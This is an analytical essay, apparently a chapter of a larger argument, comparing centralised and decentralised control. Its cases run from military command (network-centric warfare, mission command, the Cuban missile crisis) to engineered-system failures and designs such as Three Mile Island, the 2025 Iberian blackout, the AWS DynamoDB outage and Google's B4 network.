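Smith (2010), in *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War*, sets out the reasoning behind network-centric warfare. Units on a network share information more easily, which improves the information and gives everyone a similar picture of the battle. They can then work together and coordinate their own movements without waiting for orders, so the force acts faster and gets better results. Some theorists accepted that the fog of war would never lift completely, but thought it was enough to see more clearly than the enemy.

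Two of the leading theorists of network-centric warfare, David Alberts and Richard Hayes, wanted to push decisions out to the edge of the organisation and argued that a mission need not have a single commander. But the network linking the units would also let a general direct each one personally. Roman warned that armed forces usually respond to new information technology by centralising control further and making their hierarchies more rigid.

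McMaster's 2003 critique concerns the promise of "dominant battlespace knowledge", the planners' term for awareness of everything relevant to a decision, together with the ability to predict the enemy's next actions and the outcome of combat with great confidence. He found that the Pentagon's concept for future operations contradicted itself. It described enemies as adaptive and hard to predict, then reduced them to "a system of nodes and linkages". It also acknowledged that both sides would fight for information, but assumed that the Americans would win that fight.

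McMaster still credited live imagery and a clear picture of friendly forces with making units much more agile in the invasion of Iraq that year. Of the kinds of certainty van Creveld describes, better networks help most with certainty about one's own forces, which want their headquarters to know where they are. An enemy has good reason to hide from the same sensors, as the Red commander in Millennium Challenge 2002 did by sending his orders by courier.

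Smith has a different objection, that the theorists treat command as little more than making decisions and neglect authority and leadership. He compares Frederick the Great, Napoleon and Eisenhower, and lists nine elements of command, including nerve, expertise and the individual commander. The list is too broad to test easily, but the objection is sound, because even a perfectly informed headquarters depends on tired and frightened people to carry out its orders.

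### Live video in Ukraine

Commanders in Ukraine can see far more than an American colonel could from his helicopter. Both sides often attack with groups of two or three soldiers. An officer in a distant command post can watch such a group on live drone video and tell the soldiers by radio which tree line to reach next. Russia has been introducing a digital system called Svod, which combines drone, satellite and other intelligence into one picture for its commanders.

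Roger McDermott, a specialist in Russian military thought, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that senior officers are tempted to interfere because they can see so much. A brigade commander can now observe events that once only a battalion, company or platoon commander on the spot would have seen. But an icon that shows a company's position on a screen does not necessarily show whether its leader has slept in the past 48 hours or whether the soldiers trust their new replacements. McDermott adds that an army can shorten the time between finding and hitting a target while its decision-making stays rigid. Headquarters can still distort information as they pass it on, even over a fast network.

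He finds the same problem in the memoirs of Aleksandr Svechin, a Russian officer who left General Headquarters to take over the 6th Finnish Rifle Regiment in August 1915. Near Buividy, higher headquarters ordered Svechin to stay forward and protect the flank of another corps. By the time the order arrived, his regiment had been withdrawing for hours. Division headquarters still sent him what amounted to a reprimand. When Svechin confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of his actions. Headquarters had written the reprimand largely to protect itself in its dealings with the other corps.

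On the night of 29–30 August, the regiment had to withdraw again while communications were disrupted and headquarters was unsure of the situation. Svechin largely let his battalion commanders carry out the withdrawal, and the regiment reached the new line in good order. McDermott sees this as an example of decentralised command working well.

The Buividy story shows how an outdated order can cause trouble, but it comes from Svechin, the officer who was reprimanded. The neighbouring corps may have badly needed its flank protected, and he was poorly placed to judge that. In his account, the division commander already agreed with him but the reprimand went out anyway, a problem that faster communications would not have fixed.

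McDermott's warning about drone video needs a similar qualification. Soldiers crawling along a tree line may be unable to see an enemy 100 metres away who is plainly visible from above. A distant officer watching the video then knows more about where the enemy is than they do, and directing them closely may save their lives, especially if they have had little training. Problems arise when the officer assumes that a better view of the ground also means a better understanding of the unit, or neglects the rest of the force to watch one pair of soldiers. The attack may also stall if jamming cuts the radio link and the soldiers have learned only to follow instructions.

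American forces have moved decisions upwards too. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making* argues that colonels now make decisions that captains should make, and that requests to strike a target lose valuable time going up the chain of command. The dispute is partly about goals. A captain may be the best judge of whether a strike will help his company, while a senior officer may give more weight to what a mistaken strike would do to the whole campaign.

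### Mission command and command by negation

Mission command is the usual military alternative to detailed orders. The superior decides what a subordinate has to achieve and why, and leaves the method open. Suppose a battalion commander sends a company to a bridge:

1. She states the aim, which is to hold the bridge until dark.
2. She explains its purpose, which is to keep the enemy's reserves from joining the battle on the near bank.
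3. She sets limits. The captain must not blow up the bridge, because the army needs it tomorrow, and he must stay west of a ridge that friendly artillery will be shelling.
4. The captain chooses where to put his soldiers and how to fight.
5. He reports what he is doing and anything that undermines the plan.

Knowing the purpose allows the captain to adapt. If enemy troops start crossing at a ford two kilometres upstream, holding the bridge no longer keeps them out of the battle. A captain who knows only that he must hold the bridge will stay there, while one who knows the purpose can send part of his company to the ford. He then has to report the change, or the battalion commander will plan as if the whole company were still at the bridge.

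Rosseels opens his thesis with an order given by Kurt Zeitzler, chief of staff of a German armoured group. On 13 May 1940 Zeitzler told officers that their divisions had to cross the German and Belgian borders and then the river Meuse, but that how they did it was "completely up to you".

Builder, Bankes and Nordin argue in *Command Concepts* (1999) that a commander's main contribution is a vision of the coming operation, including what the enemy will probably do and which signs would show that the vision is wrong. If the vision were perfectly sound and everyone understood it, the commander could leave the battlefield before the battle began. In practice, the most important information subordinates can send upwards is whatever contradicts the vision. This helps with the problem of short reports, because subordinates know in advance what their superior needs to hear.

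Whether mission command is suitable depends on the situation. In *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)*, Samuels (2014) distinguishes eight styles of command by who knows more about the local situation, whether subordinates should use their initiative, and whether superiors intervene when events depart from the plan.

| Who knows more locally | What subordinates should do | Superior intervenes | Superior stays out |
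| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subordinates | Use initiative | Enthusiastic amateur | Mission command |
| Subordinates | Follow orders | Restrictive control | Detached control |
| Superior | Use initiative | Directive control | Umpiring |
| Superior | Follow orders | Logistic control | Neglected control |

Samuels suggests that the British Army of 1914–16 practised restrictive control, in which superiors know less than their subordinates but act as if they knew more. Directive control might suit an operation like the D-Day landings, where the overall picture matters more than local detail. Mission command can turn into umpiring when a superior fails to pass on something important. Samuels also notes that commanders easily misjudge how much they and their subordinates know. An officer watching a drone feed, for example, may overestimate how much he knows compared with his subordinates.

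Mission command needs subordinates with enough training to choose well and superiors who trust them to do so. If a colonel punishes every decision that turns out badly, captains will soon ask for permission, whatever the official doctrine. Mission command also takes practice before a war begins. The German army examined its own performance thoroughly even after its quick victory over Poland in 1939.

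Navies use a related method, command by negation, which Hubbard and colleagues recommend for overloaded headquarters. The officer responsible for a fleet's air defence, for example, announces what he intends to do and goes ahead unless his superior objects. This suits a threat like an incoming missile, which leaves no time for a request and a reply. But the superior can stop a mistake only if he is paying attention, has time to object and knows something the subordinate does not. His power to object won't help if both rely on the same faulty radar track.

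Historians and officers doubt that armies have practised mission command as consistently as their manuals suggest. Samuels quotes a judgement that American and British forces have realised the doctrine "only in some places some of the time". He thinks modern Western armies may be closer to detached control, in which superiors give definite orders based on poor local knowledge, then leave subordinates to struggle with them. NDU Press (2020) objects to critics who fault the US Army for not matching a completely decentralised German tradition that is partly the critics' own invention. In the German campaign of 1940, usually the model example, superiors ordered the leading tanks to halt, most famously outside Dunkirk.

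According to Rosseels, many Western armies adopted mission command after studying the German victories early in the Second World War. Those victories are a weak basis for preferring it, since Germany lost the war, in large part to a Red Army that relied more on detailed orders from above. The Soviet victory doesn't prove that detailed orders work better either, because the two sides differed greatly in manpower, industry and allies.

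### Where central control worked, and where armies cannot do without it

Some military problems suit central control very well, and Britain's air defence system of 1940 is the best example. *The Failed Thermostat* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) therefore goes too far in concluding that current and future operating conditions make the idea and language of control obsolete.

Radar stations on the coast detected German aircraft over the sea, and volunteer observers followed them inland. The radar reports went to a filter room at the headquarters of Fighter Command, where staff compared overlapping sightings and worked out a single track for each raid. Four regional groups then decided which squadrons to send. Below them, controllers in each sector guided the fighters by radio until the leader in the air saw the enemy and took charge of the attack. The staff coloured the markers on their map tables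 to match five-minute segments of the clock, so a controller could see how old a report was.

The centre was useful because fighters were scarce. Without warning of where the raids were heading, the air force would have had to keep many squadrons on patrol, wasting fuel and exhausting pilots. The problem also suited central steering. A raid 100 miles away and flying at 200 miles an hour left 30 minutes to respond. The important facts were its position, height and size, and the standard response was to send fighters. The system fell far short of total control, since many bombers got through and badly damaged several airfields. But it helped Fighter Command to survive, and Germany failed to win control of the air.

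When the Germans switched to bombing at night, the system did much worse, because the centre had depended on the pilots' eyesight for the last few miles. The headquarters and radar chain were the same, but pilots could seldom find a bomber in the dark, even after a controller had brought them close. Better radar inside the aircraft later helped them do so.

Nuclear weapons need central control for a different reason. A government wants them to work whenever it orders their use, and never to go off without that order. It can't leave the decision to whoever is closest, because one captain's mistake could start a war that kills millions. The United States therefore reserves the decision to the president, requires two people to handle critical steps, and since the 1960s has fitted many weapons with locks that open only with a code. A lock prevents misuse even when the centre doesn't know what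 is happening, much like the shell in Ashby's tortoise example.

The need to prevent unauthorised or mistaken launches of nuclear weapons conflicts with the need to be able to respond to an attack. If an enemy destroyed the capital, commanders who had to wait for a code might be unable to respond. President Eisenhower gave certain senior officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies, which reduced this danger but increased the risk of an unauthorised war. Better technology can ease the conflict, but safeguards against mistaken launches still tend to make it harder to launch in the confusion after an attack.

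The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows how much can escape the control of even very attentive leaders. After American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and supervised it closely. Roman mentions Kennedy's handling of the crisis as an example of civilian leaders exercising military control. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and both commanded forces that were obedient by ordinary standards.

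On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot. Another U-2, flying from Alaska to test the air for traces of nuclear tests, strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear missiles. In the Atlantic, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. Its officers did not fire the torpedo, though accounts differ on how close they came.

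Kennedy and Khrushchev got the outcome they wanted most from the Cuban missile crisis. They removed the missiles by agreement, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate at once for the U-2 shot down over Cuba, so they had real control over the decision to escalate. But they could not reliably control the individual aircraft and vessels that might have forced them to escalate, and they depended on the judgement of officers on a Soviet submarine whom neither leader could reach. The crisis supports tighter central control in one respect, because the officers who shot down the U-2 acted on their own initiative. It also shows that central control cannot be the only safeguard, because a submarine out of radio contact has to rely on its crew.

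### What can be learned from chosen battles

The air defence of 1940 disproves the idea that central control always fails in war, and X Corps shows that a detailed plan and full authority to carry it out do not guarantee success. But famous cases cannot show how often centralised command causes defeat. Suppose 80 out of 100 armies are highly centralised, and every army has an even chance of losing, however it is commanded. About 50 will lose, and about 40 of those will be centralised. A historian who studied only the defeats would find centralised command in about 80% of them, even though it had no effect on who lost.

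Studying both successes and failures helps test a theory, but only if researchers choose the cases without the theory in mind. Builder and colleagues examined six battles, including the American successes at Midway and Inchon and the failed Allied attempt in 1944 to seize a series of bridges in the Netherlands. They acknowledge that they picked the cases to illustrate different combinations in their theory, and where a commander had left no explicit concept, they inferred an ideal one. With that much freedom, almost any victory can look like the result of a good concept. Their stated aim was only to see whether anything obvious in modern military history refuted the idea before they studied it further.

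Longer histories avoid some of this problem but tend to reach vaguer conclusions. McGrath, who covers command from Alexander the Great to the recent war in Iraq, finds that success depends on how well technology and a commander's personal technique work together. He doubts that information technology will shift the balance towards machines. His account is plausible, but it gives a general little help in judging before a battle whether technology and technique are working together well enough.

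Comparisons within one campaign provide better evidence because more of the circumstances stay the same. On the Somme, the same army headquarters commanded both the disastrous attack at Thiepval and the capture of Montauban, so its style of command cannot fully explain either result. Fighter Command fought by day and by night under the same central organisation, but pilots could see less at night, and the results differed. Neither comparison changes only who makes the decisions. Laboratory experiments can do that, although their participants do not face the danger of combat.

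## Failure and control in large engineered systems

Engineers can often reconstruct an industrial failure more precisely than historians can reconstruct a battle. Instruments record events to the second, investigators can simulate what would have happened otherwise, and usually no enemy was involved. Industrial failures are therefore good cases for testing the premise that gaps in a centre's control cause serious failures (premise 4).

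### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, as its designers intended, but its fuel still needed cooling.

1. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left valves closed in their pipes, so for eight minutes no water got through.
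2. Rising pressure opened a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped.
3. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
4. A gauge seemed to show that the cooling system was too full. The operators' training had taught them to prevent this, so they cut back the emergency cooling water.

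The valve stayed open for more than two hours, until a supervisor from the next shift had someone close a second valve. By then the core was badly damaged, and about half of it melted. Little radiation escaped.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow traced what he called normal accidents to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve made a gauge elsewhere misleading. The second is tight coupling, which means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A reactor's fuel, for example, keeps producing heat while the operators decide what to do. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for hospital staff, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain time once they have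 started.

A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, or tightly coupled without being complex. Perrow's examples are a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple. A university can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. Perrow calls accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning that they follow from the design, not that they are frequent.

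The two properties call for opposite ways of making decisions. According to a *Book Review* of Perrow's work, operators need to act promptly and independently because nobody can predict how the parts will interact, but they also need central control because each operator's actions affect the others.

| Interactions | Coupling | Example | Who should decide, according to Perrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
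| Simple | Loose | Assembly line | Either the centre or the operators |
| Simple | Tight | Dam | The centre, by fixed rules |
| Complex | Loose | University | The people on the spot |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plant | Both, which is impossible |

Perrow thought that a system with both properties and the potential for catastrophe should perhaps not exist.

Three Mile Island supports only part of this argument. The operators followed a rule that was wrong for the situation, but with more freedom they would still have had the same misleading gauge. The accident was also partly foreseen. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators worked out the problem in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that built both reactors then urged it to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. A centre that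 collected such reports and passed them on might have prevented the accident without directing the operators.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that had few accidents when, by Perrow's reasoning, they should have had many. They studied an electricity company, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes the carriers, where young crews land jets on a short, moving runway crowded with fuel and bombs. Nearly the whole crew changes about every 40 months.

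An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations officers from different units mostly settle the next day's plan by arguing and bargaining, and turn to a superior only in the rare case of a deadlock. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck can stop flight operations without asking anyone. He must do so if he sees danger, and his superiors will not punish him if he was wrong. This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the same organisation can use central authority for some purposes and local discretion for others.

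The crew also check each other constantly. Steel cables stop each landing aircraft, and four engines control the cables' resistance. The crew must set each engine for the type and weight of the aircraft. If they set it too high, the cable can tear out the aircraft's hook, and if they set it too low, the aircraft can roll off the deck. As many as a dozen people listen while the settings are read out and repeated. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, which took about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that crews across the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years.

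That record is impressive, but it covers only one task. *Chapter 1 for Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations, which may not represent the whole. For example, Rochlin and colleagues mention in a note that *Enterprise* had recently run aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because of an exercise that combined two usually separate ones.

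Aircraft carriers have become much safer. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But these figures cover all naval aircraft, not just those on carriers. The navy also introduced better aircraft and the angled flight deck, which lets a pilot who misses the cables take off again, so the way crews make decisions can account for only some of the improvement.

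In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected the record to favour the optimists but found a long series of near misses, some of which involved safety measures. For example, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with the bomber and the radar at the same time, as it would in a real attack.

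*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) praises Sagan's collection of near misses but notes that it fits both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. The near misses may show how lucky the United States was, or how well its defences worked.

### Whether the dilemma is built into the technology

Leveson and colleagues object to both sides. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He classed manufacturing and mining as less complex or less tightly coupled, but refineries, chemical plants and mines have many accidents. One reason is that his scheme covers how likely a failure is but not how much harm it can do. A bakery may have a complicated process, but it contains nothing that could poison a town. Perrow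 also acknowledged that he might have judged some systems loosely coupled because they had few accidents, which would make the theory circular.

The more important objection is that complexity and coupling are properties of a particular design, not of a whole industry. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector affects the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow's dilemma may hold for a given design, but engineers can often change the design. Looser coupling does reduce efficiency, because wider gaps between aircraft mean fewer flights.

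Leveson and colleagues doubt that aircraft carriers offer a general model either. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. They also watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without losing a battle. The sailor who stops a landing has an unusually easy decision, because an aircraft that circles back over an empty sea is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing and circles back may cross the path of another aircraft taking off. The pilot can't see the whole situation, so someone has to arrange the runways and procedures to keep the two aircraft apart.

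Accidents can also happen when every part works. In 1999, the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during its descent and produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. More reliable parts would not have prevented the crash, and neither would letting each part decide for itself. Preventing it required someone to check how the parts worked together.

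### Protection that creates weakness elsewhere

Engineers usually guard against a part failing by adding a spare. If each of two seals fails once in 100 uses, and they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000. But if something such as cold weather also disables both once in 1,000 uses, the pair fails about 11 times in 10,000, 11 times as often as the simple calculation suggests. Leveson and colleagues describe this problem in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because each joint had a second rubber ring, and both rings failed.

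Safeguards can also add new interactions. The publisher's summary of Perrow's book mentions Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. This doesn't mean safeguards generally make things worse. Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers can also remove a danger altogether, for example by using a harmless material or shaping plugs so nobody can connect the wrong wires.

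Control theory has an exact result about one kind of protection. Suppose a disturbance makes a system's output swing back and forth at a frequency *ω*. Let |*S*(j*ω*)| be the size of the swing with feedback divided by its size without it. If this ratio, the sensitivity, is 0.1, feedback removes nine-tenths of the disturbance. If it is 2, feedback doubles the disturbance. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, showed in the 1940s that for a stable system

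∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(j*ω*)| d*ω* = 0

The logarithm of the sensitivity adds up to zero over all frequencies, so a controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the surface down in one place raises it elsewhere. The main condition, given in Chen's *Principles of Feedback Design*, is that the loop's response must fall off fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in most mechanical systems.

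If the system would run away without a controller, the total is worse than zero:

∫₀^∞ ln |*S*(j*ω*)| d*ω* = π Σ Re(*p*)

Here each *p* is an unstable mode of the system, and its real part, Re(*p*), is that mode's growth rate. The faster these modes grow, the more the controller has to amplify disturbances overall.

Stein (2003), an engineer who worked on aircraft controls, proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt" because a control designer, like someone digging a ditch, can move it but never get rid of it. Real equipment behaves as designed only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Nearly all the dirt has to fit below that frequency, although in theory the designer could spread it thinly over an infinite range.

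Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to 1 hertz (one cycle per second). If its available bandwidth is 5 hertz, it can spread the resulting amplification over the remaining 4 hertz, where disturbances become about 1.8 times as large. If the bandwidth is only 2 hertz, disturbances between 1 and 2 hertz become ten times as large.

Stein uses the same reasoning to explain why short sticks are hard to balance on a hand. A short stick falls faster, and a person can react well only up to about 2 hertz. By his formula, a person who keeps the sensitivity as even as possible will amplify disturbances by a factor of about 2.2 with a 1-metre stick, 4.8 with a 25-centimetre stick and 12 with a 10-centimetre stick. At a factor of 12, the slightest error brings the stick down. Faster reactions would reduce the amplification, but better mathematics won't.

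The theorem covers only linear systems with a single feedback loop. It does not apply to a thicker wall or to a separate sensor that detects the disturbance in advance. Amplification also does no harm at frequencies where nothing disturbs the system.

Around 2000, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued that designed systems, and living things shaped by evolution, tend to be "robust yet fragile". They cope very well with the disturbances they are adapted to and badly with rare or new ones. One of Carlson and Doyle's examples is a model forest in which a designer places firebreaks to limit the damage from sparks.

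A simplified version has a strip of 100 trees and four firebreaks. Evenly spaced breaks make five blocks of 20, so any spark burns 20 trees. Suppose 90% of sparks land among the first 30 trees, next to a road. If the forester divides those 30 into three blocks of 10 and the other 70 into two blocks of 35, the average loss falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 35 = 12.5 trees. But if the road is then moved to the other end of the forest, so that 90% of sparks land among the 70 trees, the average loss rises to 32.5, whereas with even spacing it would still be 20.

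This example shows that adapting a design to known dangers can make it more vulnerable to others. That trade-off isn't inevitable, since a fifth firebreak could reduce the losses from both kinds of spark. Bode's integral is a theorem about feedback loops, and Carlson and Doyle's result concerns models with limited resources, so applying either to a hospital or a government is an analogy. The analogy can suggest where to look for a hidden weakness, but nobody has proved that organisations have a fixed amount of fragility.

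### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on a Monday, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

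A lightly loaded power line pushes up the voltage around it. Other equipment has to hold the voltage down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. Conventional power stations can do this, as can large coils called shunt reactors, which Spanish operators switched on and off by hand. Many Spanish wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power, but only in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so they absorbed less when they produced less.

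Around noon, voltage and power on the grid began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some reactors while the voltage was low during the swings.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation |
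| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
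| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each plant disconnected to avoid damage from high voltage, but it then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plants disconnected. The sequence took 24 seconds, from the transformer near Granada to the loss of the lines to France.

The automatic defences worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. They were meant to relieve a shortage of electricity by cutting off customers, which doesn't lower the voltage and can raise it by leaving lines even more lightly loaded. This fits Carlson and Doyle's description well. The side effect of the operators' earlier success in calming the oscillations also looks like Stein's dirt, but Bode's integral doesn't explain it. It came from the physics of lightly loaded lines, and a grid with more shunt reactors in service could have absorbed it.

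Most of the causes of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 were not new, although their combination was. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Some generators only had to stay connected up to 435 kilovolts, which left little or no safety margin. Others disconnected too early because their owners had set the protection below the required level. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have and faced no financial penalty for it. The European scale for grading incidents was also not suited to such a fast event. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces this part of the final report, explains that the high voltage in Spain did not count as a voltage violation because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

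Closer supervision from the control room would not have stopped the final cascade, since nobody can diagnose a new kind of failure and switch equipment by hand in 20 seconds. When the voltage began its last rise, only about 58% of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically and having generators respond to local voltage, which would move the fastest decisions away from the control room.

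But the panel also wants more central control over the rules. It recommends one voltage range for the whole system, checks on generators' protection settings, and better information for grid operators. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time how far the reactive power they were getting fell short of what they needed. They also had little information about rooftop solar panels, many of which switched themselves off as the voltage rose. Settings that may have protected individual owners' equipment endangered the grid when combined.

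This conclusion is better supported than most accounts of a disaster because the panel ran simulations. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more heavy spinning generators, which steady a grid's frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the European grid. However, investigators could not establish why about 208 MW of small wind and solar plants cut their output or disconnected in the first minute. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout new expert panel report* describes serious difficulty in getting good data from several Spanish companies.

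The blackout supports premise 4, because a disturbance moved faster than the people in charge could respond and caused great harm. It gives less support to the idea that such a gap between disturbance and response is unavoidable, since the panel concluded that existing technology could close this one.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in northern Virginia, and many other services failed with it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the cause.

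Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so one can carry on if another fails.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
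2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them everywhere and started deleting old plans.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry in the directory. Its earlier check was now out of date, and it replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address from the entry.
5. The deletion left the system in a state that blocked all further updates, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

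Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours. Related failures continued for almost 12 more hours. AWS's system for starting new virtual servers keeps a short-term lease on each physical machine, and it needs DynamoDB to renew the leases. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before it could finish them and had to be queued again.

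Suppose a program divides its time equally among 1,000 requests that each need one second of work. Each request takes about 1,000 seconds, so if requests expire after 300 seconds, none finish. If the program accepts only 100 at a time, each takes about 100 seconds and succeeds. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this kind of overload, but they recovered by limiting new work and restarting machines. The self-reinforcing overload resembles the one Hubbard and colleagues modelled in military headquarters.

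The recovery caused further trouble. New servers started before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service. That left some customers with too little capacity. Engineers fixed this by turning off the automatic removal for a few hours.

Nobody had foreseen a delay long enough to make the Enactor's check useless. The central Planner worked correctly, and the fault arose between independent copies of the Enactor that AWS had added for safety, much as Perrow and Sagan would expect. Stricter coordination would have prevented the fault, for example by rejecting an old plan at the moment an Enactor tried to apply it, so in this respect the system needed more central control.

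The spread of the failure supports the opposite conclusion. Thousands of customers and many of AWS's own services depended on one directory entry in one region. Servers that were already running kept working, and customers could still use any copies of their data in other regions. But some services elsewhere also relied on the Virginia region, so customers of the data service Redshift had login problems worldwide. AWS's list of major incidents includes five in that region from November 2020 to October 2025, although the region's size may partly explain this.

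AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks. Such limits cap the damage from a wrong automatic decision whatever its cause, so nobody has to foresee the next fault. The summary is AWS's own account and doesn't estimate what the outage cost customers, but its technical explanation is credible because it describes several embarrassing weaknesses in AWS's own design.

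### A central design that works

The blackout and the AWS outage can't show how often central control fails, because investigators write long reports about failures, not ordinary days. Google's B4 network, which carries data between its data centres, is a useful comparison because its central controller has worked well for years.

Companies usually run long-distance links at only 30–40% of capacity, so that the rest can carry the traffic if another link fails. *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google tried to avoid paying for so much unused capacity. It built a central program that divides traffic among the available routes based on how much data each site has to send and how urgent it is. Many links ran at close to 100% of capacity, and the average was 70%. This made the network two to three times as efficient as usual.

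Suppose three links between two cities each have a capacity of 10 units, and each carries 4 units of urgent traffic and 6 of routine copying. If one link fails, the other two can still carry all 12 urgent units, while copying slows from 18 units to 8. A router with information only about its own links can't arrange this nearly as well, because it has no data on what the other sites need to send.

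Central steering suited Google's network because Google had only a few dozen sites, controlled the programs that sent the data, and used the network mostly for large copying jobs that could wait. Engineers also kept an ordinary routing system underneath. If the central program malfunctioned, they could turn it off with what they called a "big red button", and traffic would take the shortest route.

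Later, more urgent services moved onto the network, and its design had to change. Each site had a single control domain, meaning that one controller managed all its switches. *B4 and After* (Hong, Mandal and colleagues, 2018) reports that several times a faulty controller disrupted all the traffic through its site. Google therefore divided newer sites into two and later four domains, so that a faulty controller would affect only part of a site.

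As Google added sites to increase capacity, the central program's calculations also slowed disproportionately. After a link failed, traffic could be lost for longer before the program found a new route. Google responded by grouping switches into larger units. The central program now plans traffic between sites, and a separate calculation divides it among the units within each site. Planning every unit's traffic in one calculation would have taken 188 times as long.

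The network's availability rose from 99% to 99.99% over five years, while its traffic grew a hundredfold. That cut the permitted downtime in a 30-day month from about seven hours to about four minutes. Google changed the hardware, the layout and the software together, so the separate control domains account for only part of the improvement. They also had a narrower purpose than delegation usually has. Google wanted to keep one controller's mistake from reaching everything at a site, and did not think that local controllers would choose better routes than the centre.

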